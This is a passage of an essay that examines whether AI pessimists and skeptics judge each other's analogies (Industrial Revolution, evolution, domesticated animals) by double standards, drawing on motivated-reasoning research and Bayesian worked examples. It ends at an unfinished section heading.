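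Even if the advocate is right about everything else, growth might be too slow to count as explosive. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples, AI makes 90 percent of tasks almost free, and output rises a hundredfold even though people still have to do the rest. Whether that growth is explosive depends on how long the increase takes.

| Time taken for a hundredfold rise | Average growth per year |
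|---|---|
| 10 years | 58 percent |
| 18 years | 29 percent |
| 40 years | 12 percent |
| 80 years | 6 percent |

Crafts estimated that Watt's steam engine took about 80 years to have its main effect on growth, and that electricity took about 40. If AI took 40 or 80 years to produce this hundredfold rise, growth would be faster than at any time in British history but well short of explosive.

A consistent version of the argument would be that growth could explode if AI can do nearly all work, including physical work, and companies can put it to use within about two decades. This version uses history only to show that growth rates can change, so the evidence for the rest has to come from AI and robotics.

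### "Great technologies always take decades"

Suppose a skeptic of explosive growth argues that AI will take decades to affect the economy because steam and electricity did. When someone mentions that growth eventually rose to a much higher rate, the skeptic replies that this happened only once and proves nothing about AI.

The critic's rule is that one event is too little evidence for a forecast. Steam's long delay is part of one event, the Industrial Revolution, but electricity and computers also took time. The critic can therefore justifiably trust the lesson about delay more than lessons drawn from the Industrial Revolution alone.

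But the delays have been getting shorter. Crafts found that the effect of computers and communications technology on productivity had "appeared quite fast". Between 1974 and 1990, these technologies added 0.68 percentage points a year to American growth, more than steam ever added in Britain. A critic who forecasts from past delays should expect AI's delay to be even shorter, or explain why the trend will stop. Narayanan and Kapoor offer one such explanation, arguing that cheaper technology does not make people and organizations change their habits any faster.

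The critic also has to explain why AI will not change how people make discoveries. Crafts (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", rather than rapid growth in the short run. He adds that AI might raise the productivity of research and so become the basis of another industrial revolution. A critic who cites Crafts on the slowness of steam but leaves this out uses only half of his argument. Narayanan and Kapoor do address faster discovery in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They argue that AI's effects would be slow even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast, because people would still have to turn the methods into products and adopt them. They add that new knowledge in areas such as medicine and economic policy will probably require experiments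 on people or organizations, and that societies are unlikely to let AI developers expand these experiments quickly.

In the same essay, they make their own comparison with the Industrial Revolution. They write that, at its start, it would have been useful to imagine an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They use this to explain why they do not look beyond the next stage of AI. The comparison is fair if that stage lasts for decades, as the age of steam did. But if AI research speeds up, the stage they decline to predict might begin while people are still preparing for the one before it. They acknowledge that they see no need to look further because they reject scenarios of sudden takeoff.

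Advocates of gradual change often find the slow pace reassuring because it gives governments time to adapt, but governments may not use that time. Britain kept the Corn Laws, tariffs that protected powerful landowners, until 1846, 77 years after Watt's patent. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this. They expect AI to bring familiar problems such as inequality, and they call for policies to make society more resilient instead of assuming that adaptation will happen by itself. They also give an example of a quicker response. After automated trading was thought to have contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, new rules included automatic halts to trading. But introducing those rules was a much smaller change than repealing the Corn Laws.

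Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, shows that someone can accept both lessons. He argues that widely useful technologies usually transform societies, but gradually and unevenly. He then says that if AI replaced human labor in most areas, the closest precedents would be the Industrial Revolution and the beginning of farming. He explains that he treats the two lessons differently because they apply to AI systems with different abilities.

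### Early losses and later gains

Optimists about jobs stress the long-run outcome. Future Skills Centre's *Artificial intelligence and employment* concludes that AI's speed of adoption and effects on employment will probably resemble those of earlier technologies. The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, an account of Crafts's 2021 research, says that past industrial revolutions changed which jobs people did without massively reducing employment.

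An account of the Industrial Revolution could leave out the people who lost out. When machines began to spin cotton, yarn became plentiful, and handloom weavers' weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805. Then power looms spread, and by 1830 their pay was back to 75 pence. A weaver who was 20 in 1805 was 45 by then. The number of handloom weavers fell from about 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. New clerical and other lower-middle-class jobs appeared over the same period, but that does not show that former weavers got them.

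Both optimistic sources address this problem. The Sussex account says governments must help displaced workers move to new jobs. The Future Skills Centre considers whether AI will spread too quickly for retraining to work, and expects that it will not. The optimists would be inconsistent if they promised that AI will transform the economy within a few years and then cited the nineteenth century to show that workers will have time to adjust.

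Other writers stress the early losses. According to Crafts, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey treats the wage figures as a warning about AI, while Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe a long wait before workers benefited. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore accept that the benefits came, and they explain both the early losses and the later gains. In their account, machines first displace workers, but growth then creates new tasks that people do better than machines, although workers may be slow to move into them.

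Crafts's finding that labor's share of income hardly changed is awkward for the pessimists. They also have to say what workers' wages would have been without the Industrial Revolution. Britain's population was growing unusually fast, and Crafts estimates that under earlier conditions this growth would have cut real wages by about 25 percent by 1820. Instead, they rose by about 12 percent between 1770 and 1820. Industrial workers may have been miserable and still have been better off than they would have been in a Britain with as many people and no new industry. The weavers still lost out, even though average wages rose.

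In Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution, wages caught up because the growing stock of machinery still needed people to work with it. The most important difference is that AI might be able to do nearly all human work. Investment could then go into more AI workers instead, and the process that raised wages might not happen again. Explosive growth is most plausible under that same assumption, so someone who predicts it because AI will replace labor can't use Victorian wages to show that workers will eventually gain. They could argue that people will own shares in AI companies or receive government payments, but that would be a different way of sharing the gains. A pessimist who expects AI to replace nearly all labor also can't use the length of Engels' pause to predict how long workers would wait for wages to catch up.

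## Why do people test unwelcome arguments harder?

Most of the double standards in the cases so far were small, and little suggests anyone intended them. The writers pointed out real differences, but did so more readily in the other side's comparisons. Psychologists have studied this habit since at least the 1970s, mostly with arguments about capital punishment, gun control and other political questions.

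### The same evidence, read from two sides

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) reported the best-known experiment in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 48 with firm, consistent opinions about the death penalty, half of them supporters and half opponents. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time, while the other compared neighboring states with different laws. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so the method could not explain why students preferred one finding.

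The students rated each study from −8 to 8 after reading about its methods, some criticisms, and its authors' replies. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people recruited online in 2014. The table gives the average ratings of how convincing each study was.

| Readers | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
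|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | 0.1 |
| Supporters, 2014 | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| Opponents, 2014 | −1.5 | 0.7 |

Every group found the study that supported its view more convincing. The opponents in 1979 were not very enthusiastic about the study that favored them, but they rated the other one much lower.

The 1979 students also reported how far each result moved them before they saw any details. When opponents knew only that a study had found deterrence, they reported moving 0.4 points toward the death penalty. After reading the details and criticisms, they reported a shift of 0.9 points against it. Supporters reported moving 0.7 points against the death penalty after seeing only the unwelcome study's result, then 0.7 points in its favor after reading the rest. The unwelcome findings apparently had some influence until readers had reasons to dismiss them.

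People widely cite the experiment for a stronger claim, that mixed evidence pushes the two sides further apart, according to *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996). The students said their views had become more extreme, but they were estimating their own change. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) had people judge essays on two controversial issues in four studies. They found substantial bias in those judgments, and also found polarization when people reported their own change of attitude on capital punishment. But Guess and Coppock say that no replication has found polarization by comparing people's opinions before and after the experiment. Kuhn and Lao concluded that genuine polarization occurs, but infrequently.

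The 1979 experiment also had no control group, because every student read both studies. Guess and Coppock randomly gave other participants different mixtures of evidence. Among people with moderate opinions, each report that the death penalty deters crime raised belief in that effect by about a quarter point on a seven-point scale, and each contrary report lowered it by about as much. People with extreme opinions did not move away from the evidence either. People can apparently call an unwelcome study poor and still learn something from it. A skeptic who ridicules the evolution analogy in public may likewise have become slightly more worried because of it.

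### A stricter threshold

Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) studied how much evidence people want before they accept bad news. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of their experiments. Ditto and Lopez told people that a saliva test would detect a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They told some that the test strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color. People who were hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result.

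In another experiment, people read unflattering information about a student, one card at a time, until they reached a firm conclusion about his intelligence. Those who liked him turned over more cards. In both cases, people needed more evidence to accept a conclusion they did not want.

An argument can be unwelcome because it brings bad news, as with the enzyme deficiency, or because it contradicts what its readers already believe, as with the death penalty studies. Bad news alone seems to be enough to make people test an argument harder. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, describe an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda in which men and women judged an argument linking caffeine to a disease that supposedly occurs only in women. Women found the argument weaker than men did, although presumably neither group knew much about the subject.

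People who test unwelcome arguments harder are more likely to be defending something they already believe, or have argued for in public, than resisting bad news. Pessimists about AI often reserve their objections for reassuring analogies, even though a catastrophe would be bad news for them too.

### A longer search for flaws

Edwards and Smith examined how people respond to arguments they disagree with. They recorded students' opinions, and four to six weeks later 54 of the students judged 14 short arguments, one on each side of seven issues. One argument was that courts might sentence innocent people to death, so the death penalty should be abolished. The instructions were to judge only how well the conclusion followed from the premise, whether or not the students agreed with it.

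On five of the seven issues, the students rated arguments against their own views about half as strong as arguments for them, and spent longer reading the opposing arguments. The exceptions were the execution of murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers. Edwards and Smith suggest that the students knew less about these two issues and so were less motivated to attack the arguments.

In a second experiment, 85 students with similar knowledge of the death penalty read one argument against it and listed their thoughts. Supporters of the death penalty listed 5.21 thoughts on average, mostly refutations, while opponents listed 3.45. If people just remembered more points for their own side, both groups should have listed about the same number. Edwards and Smith conclude that people deliberately search their memories for ways to undermine an argument they dislike. Supporters with strong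 feelings also repeated themselves more, although the instructions asked for distinct points. A long list of objections to an analogy may therefore contain only a few separate problems.

The evidence for this search is somewhat indirect. The students listed their thoughts after rating the argument, and people may feel they owe more explanation when they reject a claim than when they accept it. Edwards and Smith doubt that this explains the result, because they asked the students to rate the argument's strength, not to accept or reject it. Edwards and Smith also did not measure how familiar each argument was, and an unfamiliar argument may take longer to read.

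Taber and Lodge (*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, 2006) found a similar pattern with arguments about affirmative action and gun control. People argued against the unwelcome arguments and accepted the welcome ones with little criticism. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they tended to choose their own side's. The bias was greatest among people with strong opinions and a lot of political knowledge. If the same is true of AI, expertise will not protect people from the bias and may even make it worse, because experts can think of more objections to arguments they dislike. Someone who reads mainly one side's forums can also pick up objections to the other side's analogies without looking for them.

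A critic who searches longer for flaws in one analogy than in another can reach unequal verdicts even if he applies the same standard to both. Suppose two analogies each have five flaws, and the critic has a 10 percent chance per minute of noticing each flaw he has not yet found. He rejects an analogy if he finds three. If he spends two minutes on the analogy he likes, he will find about one flaw on average. If he spends ten minutes on the analogy he dislikes, he will find slightly more than three on average, so he will usually reject only that one.

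An accuser should respond differently to the two mechanisms. A critic who merely searched less for flaws in his own analogy should discount it once somebody shows him the ones he missed. A critic with a stricter threshold for opponents may admit that both analogies have the same flaw but insist that it is serious only in his opponents' analogy. It can be hard to tell which mechanism is at work. The people who kept staring at the test strip may have wanted more proof of the deficiency, or been looking for a way to escape the conclusion.

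### Why analogies are easy to reject

None of these experiments set out to study analogies, so they are only indirect evidence about the AI debate. But there is some reason to expect at least as much bias there. Kunda (1990), in *The case for motivated reasoning*, argues that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can construct justifications that seem reasonable. A hostile reader may find few good objections to a large, careful experiment, but can always find some to an analogy, because any two things differ. For example, a critic can correctly point out that chimpanzees have wild ancestors or that electricity needs wires.

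A person's opinion of the conclusion might also affect how similar the two cases seem. *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) describes reasoning as a network of connected beliefs and feelings, which can go wrong when mistaken or overweighted ones dominate it. On this account, someone who is already sure that AI will be safe may sincerely see less resemblance between a language model and a chimpanzee than a pessimist does. That person would not feel they were making an excuse, which may be why accusations of bad faith rarely persuade the accused.

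### Limited time and a friendly audience

The students in the first experiment by Edwards and Smith worked in separate cubicles, at their own pace, and expected their opinions to stay confidential. Time pressure and a wish to please an audience are therefore unlikely to explain how they judged the arguments. Writers in a public debate face both pressures, which can make their published criticism one-sided even if their private judgments are fair.

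Suppose a pessimist about AI has time to criticize only one of two analogies, one suggesting that AI is dangerous and the other that it is safe. She thinks they are equally bad. Criticizing the alarming one would remove a poor reason for a belief she considers true, while criticizing the reassuring one might persuade some readers to give up a belief she considers false and dangerous. She therefore criticizes the reassuring one, and an optimist in the same position would criticize the alarming one. If she makes this choice fifty times, she will have published fifty criticisms of optimists and none of pessimists, without judging any analogy unfairly. Whether she used her time well depends partly on whether she is right about AI.

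Because of her choices, though, her readers learn what is wrong with the optimists' analogies but not with their own side's. The flaws in their own side's analogies can then go unnoticed for years, even though these readers would recognize them if anyone mentioned them.

Audiences can strengthen this tendency. On a forum where most readers fear AI, a post that criticizes a reassuring analogy is likely to win praise and links, while one that criticizes an alarming analogy may win less of both. Some readers may even accuse its author of helping the other side. Writers can learn, without deciding to be partisan, which criticisms readers reward. The same incentives exist among optimists, especially in companies and online communities where worry about AI is unfashionable.

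An audience's makeup also affects how many objections an analogy attracts. Suppose a forum has 80 pessimists and 20 optimists, and each reader has a 5 percent chance of objecting to a flawed analogy if they reject its conclusion and a 1 percent chance if they accept it. A reassuring analogy will get 4.2 objections on average, while an equally flawed alarming one will get 1.8. Barnett's impression that people on such forums object more to analogies with domesticated animals than to analogies with aliens could therefore be accurate even if pessimists are no more selective than optimists. The person who receives the objections, however, will feel as though the whole forum has a double standard.

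### What silence shows

All this makes silence weak evidence that someone accepts an analogy. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a well-known pessimist accepts an ally's flawed comparison. If the pessimist accepts it, there is a 99 percent chance that she won't criticize it. If she sees the flaw, there may still be a 90 percent chance that she won't criticize it, because she is busy, has other arguments to criticize, or never expected anyone to ask. Her silence should then raise the reader's estimate that she accepts the comparison only from 50 to about 52 percent.

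A writer's silence is stronger evidence when she had a good occasion to speak. If the same pessimist reviewed her ally's book chapter by chapter, the chance that she would notice the flaw and leave it out might be only 30 percent. Her silence should then raise the estimate to about 77 percent. Many silences over a long period are stronger evidence than one, but not in proportion to their number, because the same lack of time or the same audience may explain them all.

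Someone who suspects a double standard can usually learn more by asking directly. Ajeya Cotra conceded a weakness on her own side when asked about her analogy of the child heir, and MacAskill's critic did the same when challenged. Before those exchanges, an accuser could have assumed that neither had ever questioned their own side.

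## When is unequal scrutiny justified?

Testing an unwelcome argument harder is sometimes reasonable, because a surprising conclusion is some evidence that the argument is faulty. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend who reports seeing a wild animal in Berkeley, California. Her listener can believe her if she says it was a coyote, but can reasonably assume that she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating if she says it was a polar bear, although she is the same friend with the same eyesight. The polar bear report should still make the listener slightly less sure that there are no polar bears in Berkeley.

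Similarly, someone with good reasons to think that people will keep control of AI may suspect a comparison that points to disaster before finding a flaw in it, and a pessimist may do the same with a comforting one. Both should still let the unwelcome argument change their views somewhat, and they can work out roughly how much.

### Telepathy and its judges

Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, examined whether scientists judge research by its results. In his first study, advanced graduate students in the sciences rated research reports higher when the reports agreed with their beliefs, and the effect was larger among those with stronger beliefs. His second study found the same preference among practicing scientists on opposite sides of a controversy.

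The blogger Ersby (2013), in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, describes the second study in more detail. Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics and asked them to judge an invented telepathy experiment. Versions differed in whether the experiment had good methods, such as sound randomization and judges who did not know the right answers, and in whether it found telepathy. Both groups favored results that matched their beliefs. The skeptics did so slightly more, though the difference was only marginally significant. Only 38 percent of the parapsychologists and 30 percent of the skeptics replied, so those who did may not have been typical.

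The skeptics' preference is partly defensible. If telepathy is as unlikely as they think, a positive result probably came from an unreported fault in the experiment. But the quality of the reported methods does not depend on the result. Similarly, an unwelcome conclusion can make a reader suspect that an analogy has a hidden flaw, but it does not make any particular disanalogy more relevant.

### How far should an unwelcome argument move someone?

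Suppose a reader is 80 percent confident of a claim H, such as that people will keep control of AI. The reader then reads an argument that is equally likely to be good or worthless. Good arguments reach the true conclusion 90 percent of the time, and worthless ones 50 percent of the time. The reader can judge which kind this one is only by its conclusion.

1. A good argument will support H with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and oppose it with probability 0.26. A worthless argument will do either with probability 0.50.
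2. If the argument supports H, the chance that it is good is therefore 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), or about 0.60. If it opposes H, the chance is 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or about 0.34.
3. An opposing argument will turn up with probability 0.30 if H is true and 0.70 if H is false. After meeting one, the reader's confidence in H should be 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 0.63.

It is therefore rational to rate the unwelcome argument much lower than the welcome one, but the unwelcome argument should still reduce the reader's confidence considerably. A reader might mistakenly treat the low rating of 0.34 as new information about the argument and repeat the third step with 0.34 in place of 0.50. Confidence would then fall only to 0.70. This counts the reader's original belief twice, since the rating was low only because the reader already believed H.

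| What the reader does | Confidence in H afterward |
|---|---|
| Takes full account of one opposing argument | 0.63 |
| Lowers its rating first, then updates on the lowered rating | 0.70 |
| Takes full account of one independent argument on each side | 0.80 |
| Accepts the supporting argument and discards the opposing one | 0.90 |

A reader who follows the rules of probability cannot expect to become more confident on average. In this example, the argument has a 62 percent chance of supporting H, which would raise confidence to 0.90, and a 38 percent chance of opposing it, which would lower confidence to 0.63. The average is 0.80, where the reader began. A reader who discards every opposing argument can expect an average of 0.86. Kevin Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, thinks most people wrongly blame political polarization largely on irrationality, but he points out that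 standard rational models cannot explain predictable changes of opinion.

The other side can make the same calculation. Someone who assigns H a probability of 0.20 can reasonably rate the first reader's favorite arguments at 0.34. Prior beliefs can therefore clear both readers of unfairness, but they don't show which reader is right. That depends on whether the readers had good grounds for their initial confidence.

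### Cebes and the hidden flaw

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), Thomas Kelly distinguishes two ways a prior belief can lead someone to reject an argument. In his example, Socrates offers Cebes an argument that people have immortal souls, which Cebes does not believe. In one version, Cebes reasons that the argument must have a flaw somewhere because its conclusion is false, and he looks no further. In the other, his suspicion makes him examine the argument so closely that he finds a word whose meaning changes between the premises and the conclusion, which he would have missed if he had started out neutral.

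Kelly thinks the first response is usually illegitimate and the second is fine. The flaw that Cebes found is real, and it would be just as good a reason to reject the argument if a believer in immortal souls had found it. Kelly allows exceptions for the first response. For example, Zeno's contemporaries could reasonably reject his arguments that motion is impossible even if they could not say what was wrong with them. But few claims about AI are as certain as the existence of motion.

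A dogmatist might defend the first response by arguing that any evidence against a true belief must be misleading, so it is safe to ignore. Kelly replies that this makes people's beliefs depend on the order in which they hear things. If two equally reliable authorities disagree, the dogmatist will side with the one he consulted first, which he may have chosen only because its office was closer to his home.

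Counting a prior belief twice has a milder form of the same fault. Suppose a neutral reader, at 0.50, reads one argument for H and one against, and counts the prior twice each time. The reader will end at 0.54 if the supporting argument came first and at 0.46 if it came second, though the right answer is 0.50 in either order. A reader could therefore end up leaning toward pessimism after reading Yudkowsky and Soares before Barnett and colleagues, or toward optimism after reading them in the opposite order.

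Prior beliefs also affect which explanations people think of. Pessimists attribute a chatbot's kindness to its training, and optimists attribute its misbehavior to the human writing it learned from. Both explanations may be sound, and Kelly argues that a plausible alternative does weaken the evidence for the original explanation. But neither side looks as hard for an alternative when it expected the behavior.

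### Correcting for a lopsided search

*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) describes Kelly as defending selective scrutiny as practically rational. He regards how long someone spends on an argument as a practical matter, which may depend on whether they have a flight to catch. He also does not think it unreasonable that scientists work much harder to explain results that conflict with an accepted theory than results that fit it.

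However, Kelly's defense has a limit. Suppose a listener's only source of information about a man called Leopold passes on everything bad about him and withholds everything good. The listener can reasonably think badly of Leopold, but only until they learn about the filtering. People who search harder for flaws in unwelcome arguments filter their own evidence in a similar way. Kelly thinks they may be reasonable in believing what their evidence supports if they don't know they do this. Once they know, they should be less confident of the beliefs that have benefited from the habit. This applies to anyone who accuses an opponent of an isolated demand for rigor, since they evidently know about the habit.

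The correction for unequal scrutiny can be large. Suppose a critic has a 10 percent chance per minute of noticing each flaw in an analogy. He spends two minutes on his favorite analogy and finds one flaw, then spends ten minutes on his opponent's and finds three. His best estimate should be that each has about five. He does not have to spend another eight minutes on his favorite, but he should not conclude that it has fewer flaws.

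Kelly applies this to beliefs that people have held for a long time. Someone may adopt a view early in life for poor reasons, then gather much better ones over the years. Because holding the view may have influenced which considerations the person found, Kelly thinks they should usually be somewhat less confident than those considerations alone would suggest. People on either side who have argued about AI risk for a decade are in much the same position.

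### When mixed evidence rightly pushes people apart

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argue in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that two careful people can read the same mixed evidence and both rightly become more confident in opposite views. This is a stronger claim than a defense of unequal ratings. It can't happen in the worked example, where one argument on each side leaves everyone's confidence unchanged, but it can if people also have beliefs about how the evidence came about.

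Their example reinterprets the Stanford experiment on the death penalty. Alice is 80 percent confident that the death penalty deters murder, but thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that most experts agree with her. She assumes that when the experts are right, studies support the truth nine times in ten. When the experts are wrong, their bias pushes results away from the truth, so studies are equally likely to support either side. Alice then reads one study on each side. This split is more likely if the experts are wrong, and she thinks they probably disagree with her, so it suggests that she is right. Her confidence should rise to about 88 percent. Bob starts with the opposite beliefs, so his confidence that the death penalty deters murder should fall from 20 percent to about 12 percent.

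Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment cannot rule out that the Stanford students reasoned this way. Similarly, a pessimist about AI might say that most experts work for companies with a financial interest in optimism, while a skeptic might say that the study of AI risk attracts people who are already worried. Either would need separate evidence of that bias, because the final level of confidence does not show whether the reasoning was sound. For example, a reader who starts at 0.80 and wrongly counts the prior twice will end between 0.86 and 0.88 after one argument on each side, almost exactly where Alice does.

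Jern and colleagues tested whether people can reason like this by giving 417 people recruited online a problem about invented diseases. Participants saw how common four diseases were among earlier patients, then judged which of two classes of disease a new patient had. They then saw two test results that pointed to different classes. For some participants, the result supporting their first judgment named a common disease and the other named a rare one, so they should have doubted the result naming the rare disease and become more confident in their judgment. For others, the result against their judgment named the more common disease, so they should have become less confident. A control group saw results that named only the classes, which gave them no reason to change their minds.

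The researchers reminded some participants that the two tests could not both be accurate. Of these participants, 43 percent became more confident when they should have, compared with 22 percent of the control group, and 63 percent became less confident when they should have, compared with 39 percent of the control group. Many people got it wrong, but the group as a whole moved in the right direction. The diseases were imaginary and nobody had argued about them in public, so the experiment shows that people can discount evidence sensibly, but not that they do so in a heated debate.

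In 1991 the psychologist Scott Plous had supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that was safely contained. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and the opponents more certain that it is not. Jern and colleagues suggest that both groups could be reasoning soundly. People who expect breakdowns even in a safe plant can take the containment as evidence of safety, while people who think a safe plant would not break down at all can take the breakdown as evidence of danger. People could read the 2026 break-ins by AI agents in the same two ways, so it is useful to ask how often we should expect a safe system to fail.

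Some reasoning can't be defended this way. Jern and colleagues warn that people who reject the less likely result entirely, instead of leaving some chance that it is correct, will become overconfident. They also describe a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favors red whether the next spin is red, black or green. No prior beliefs can justify that. A pessimist would make the same mistake by counting an AI's good behavior as a sign of concealment and its bad behavior as a sign of malice. So would a skeptic who took a quiet year as proof that AI is safe and a year of contained accidents as proof that the safeguards work.

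### Does a stronger conclusion need a better analogy?

It is often fair for a critic to demand more of one analogy because it supports a bolder claim. For example, a reader can consistently accept the chimpanzee analogy as an illustration of what might go wrong and reject the dragon analogy as proof that everyone will die.

Reassuring claims about AI risk can be as bold as alarming ones, which is the best reply to skeptics who demand more evidence from pessimists because extinction is an extreme outcome. Belrose and Pope's estimate of a 1 percent risk of extinction is as confident as an estimate of 99 percent and needs equally good evidence. These skeptics may have overlooked how much certainty the low estimate requires.

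It also matters whether the critic says how much evidence would be enough. In research on psi, a term for telepathy and similar supposed abilities, skeptics have long demanded unusually strong evidence. George Williams complains in *Are Different Standards Warranted to Evaluate Psi?* that this leaves the required standard unclear. A critic can avoid this complaint by stating a prior and sticking to it. With arguments like those in the worked example, a reader who starts at 0.80 should drop below 0.50 after two independent opposing arguments, while a reader who starts at 0.99 should need six. The second reader can justifiably ask for more arguments than the first, but not for a seventh. Six versions of the evolution analogy would not count as six arguments, because they are not independent.

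### Do costlier mistakes call for more care?

Pessimists can say that wrongly trusting a reassuring analogy might kill everyone, whereas wrongly trusting an alarming one would only delay some benefits. They therefore examine reassuring analogies more carefully. Skeptics can reply that drastic policies might also do harm by delaying cures for diseases, concentrating power in governments or starting a war over datacenters. Both sides can point to the harm a mistake might do, so this argument cannot by itself justify examining only one side's analogies.

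A more basic reply is that how bad a mistake would be affects what people should do, not how likely a conclusion is to be true. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent a catastrophe a hundred times as bad as the precaution itself. It is worth taking if the chance of the catastrophe is above 1 percent. If the precaution is thirty times as burdensome as first thought, the chance has to be above 30 percent. Neither threshold is an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. People should leave a building when the fire alarm sounds even if most alarms are false, but that doesn't make this alarm more likely to be real.

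High stakes justify spending more time scrutinizing an argument, as long as the critic then corrects for having looked harder for flaws in it than in others. But the extra time should go to whichever argument the decision depends on. For a pessimist who wants to halt AI development, that may well be an alarming analogy, because if it fails, so does the case for a policy with very large downsides.

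### Does a familiar source case deserve more trust?

People know far more about dogs than about aliens, and more about how children learn than about the pressures on early humans. Pope gave this as one reason for preferring the human learning analogy to the evolution analogy. It is a good reason up to a point, because drawing a reliable lesson from a source case requires knowing what happened in it and why.

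But a lesson also has to apply to AI. Suppose a reader is 95 percent sure why bred dogs turned out gentle, but sees only a 20 percent chance that the same cause operates in AI training. The chance that the reader has the right cause and that it operates in training is 19 percent. If the reader is only 60 percent sure why evolution produced humans who do not care about spreading genes, but sees a 50 percent chance that the same cause operates in training, the combined chance is 30 percent. On these estimates, evolution is the better guide even though it is less familiar. Other estimates would favor dog breeding, so anyone who prefers an analogy because it is familiar still has to argue that it resembles AI training.

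Familiarity can also make an analogy look worse than it is. People can list a dozen ways dogs differ from AI because they know so much about dogs, but they can't do the same for aliens. If critics judge analogies by how many differences they can name, they will penalize analogies to the things they know best. This gives some support to Barnett's complaint about how people receive his comparison of AI with domesticated animals.

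### Conditions that an opponent can check

MacCoun (1998) observes that calling a social scientist biased is rarely neutral, because it implies that the person has broken a norm. One such norm, which he takes from the sociologist Robert Merton, is to judge scientific claims by impersonal criteria. Someone who treats two analogies unequally should therefore be able to give reasons that do not depend on whose analogies they are. The conditions below state this requirement in a form the other side can check.

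| Unequal scrutiny is justified if | How an opponent can check |
|---|---|
| The critic's prior confidence rests on evidence other than the analogies in dispute | Ask for that evidence, and whether the confidence would survive without those analogies |
| The critic names a flaw that does not depend on rejecting the conclusion, or admits to relying on prior belief alone | See whether people who accept the conclusion can recognize the flaw |
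| The unwelcome argument still counts for something | Ask how confident the critic was before and after it, and which past arguments lowered that confidence |
| The critic allows for having searched one side harder | Ask how long the critic looked for flaws in the favored analogy, and what correction followed |
| Any appeal to strength, stakes or familiarity holds for both sides | Ask in advance what evidence would be enough, then apply that standard to an equally bold or costly claim that the critic accepts |

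A critic who fails one of these checks has no justification for the unequal scrutiny, but may still be right about the analogy, since an unfair search can find a real flaw. Few of the writers discussed so far have published enough for an opponent to make all five checks. Pope came fairly close. In 2022 he put numbers on how much he relied on human learning and on evolution, and he later said that machine learning results had changed his mind.

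## How often does each side apply a double standard?

Nobody seems to have counted how often AI pessimists and skeptics apply double standards to each other's analogies. In *Against most AI risk analogies*, Barnett's impression that people choose analogies selectively rests mainly on two examples, the chimpanzee and evolution analogies. These examples may show that the habit exists, but not how common it is or whether the other side shares it.

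The cases discussed so far don't show how often each side applies a double standard either, because they are not a representative sample. Most are known because someone complained in public or because the comparison was already famous. Many come from a few writers, and some of the arguments are attributed to imaginary advocates.

Counting complaints can be badly misleading because one side may complain more than the other. Suppose each side rejects 1,000 of the other's analogies and applies a double standard in 300 of those cases. If skeptics complain publicly about 10 percent of the pessimists' double standards, and pessimists complain about 2 percent of the skeptics', a reader will find 30 complaints against pessimists and 6 against skeptics. Pessimists will look five times as unfair, although both sides apply double standards equally often.

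### Catalogs of comparisons

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies for AI, including "god-like AI", weapons of mass destruction, "autocomplete on steroids" and "the new electricity". He sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or what side effects it has. Maas also considers how an analogy can affect policy. For example, calling AI a product suggests that product safety law can deal with it, though such law may miss risks that arise during development.

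Maas's survey does not record who uses each analogy, who rejects it, or what they rely on instead. Sorting the list by camp would help only a little, because both camps use some of the same entries. For example, "animal" covers both the chimpanzee and the golden retriever. Maas also declines to say which analogies are better, because he holds that an analogy can't be "wrong", only more or less suitable for some purpose. His list could still help researchers look for arguments about analogies.

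Other researchers have studied AI metaphors in the news, European law, medicine and education. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* (2025) reviews dozens of these studies but found no academic analysis of the metaphors in debates about AI safety, such as "guardrails" and "alignment". The review drew mainly on papers from 2025, so it may have missed some work, but it suggests that most of the first step toward counting double standards has yet to be done.

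In *From tools to thieves*, the largest study Making Science Public describes, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 12,000 metaphors for AI, such as "friend" and "library," from the American public over 12 months. According to Making Science Public, the metaphors became warmer and more humanlike over time, while AI seemed less competent. Participants supplied their own metaphors and did not judge anyone else's, so the study can't show whether people judge some analogies more strictly than others.

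### Arguments on one podcast

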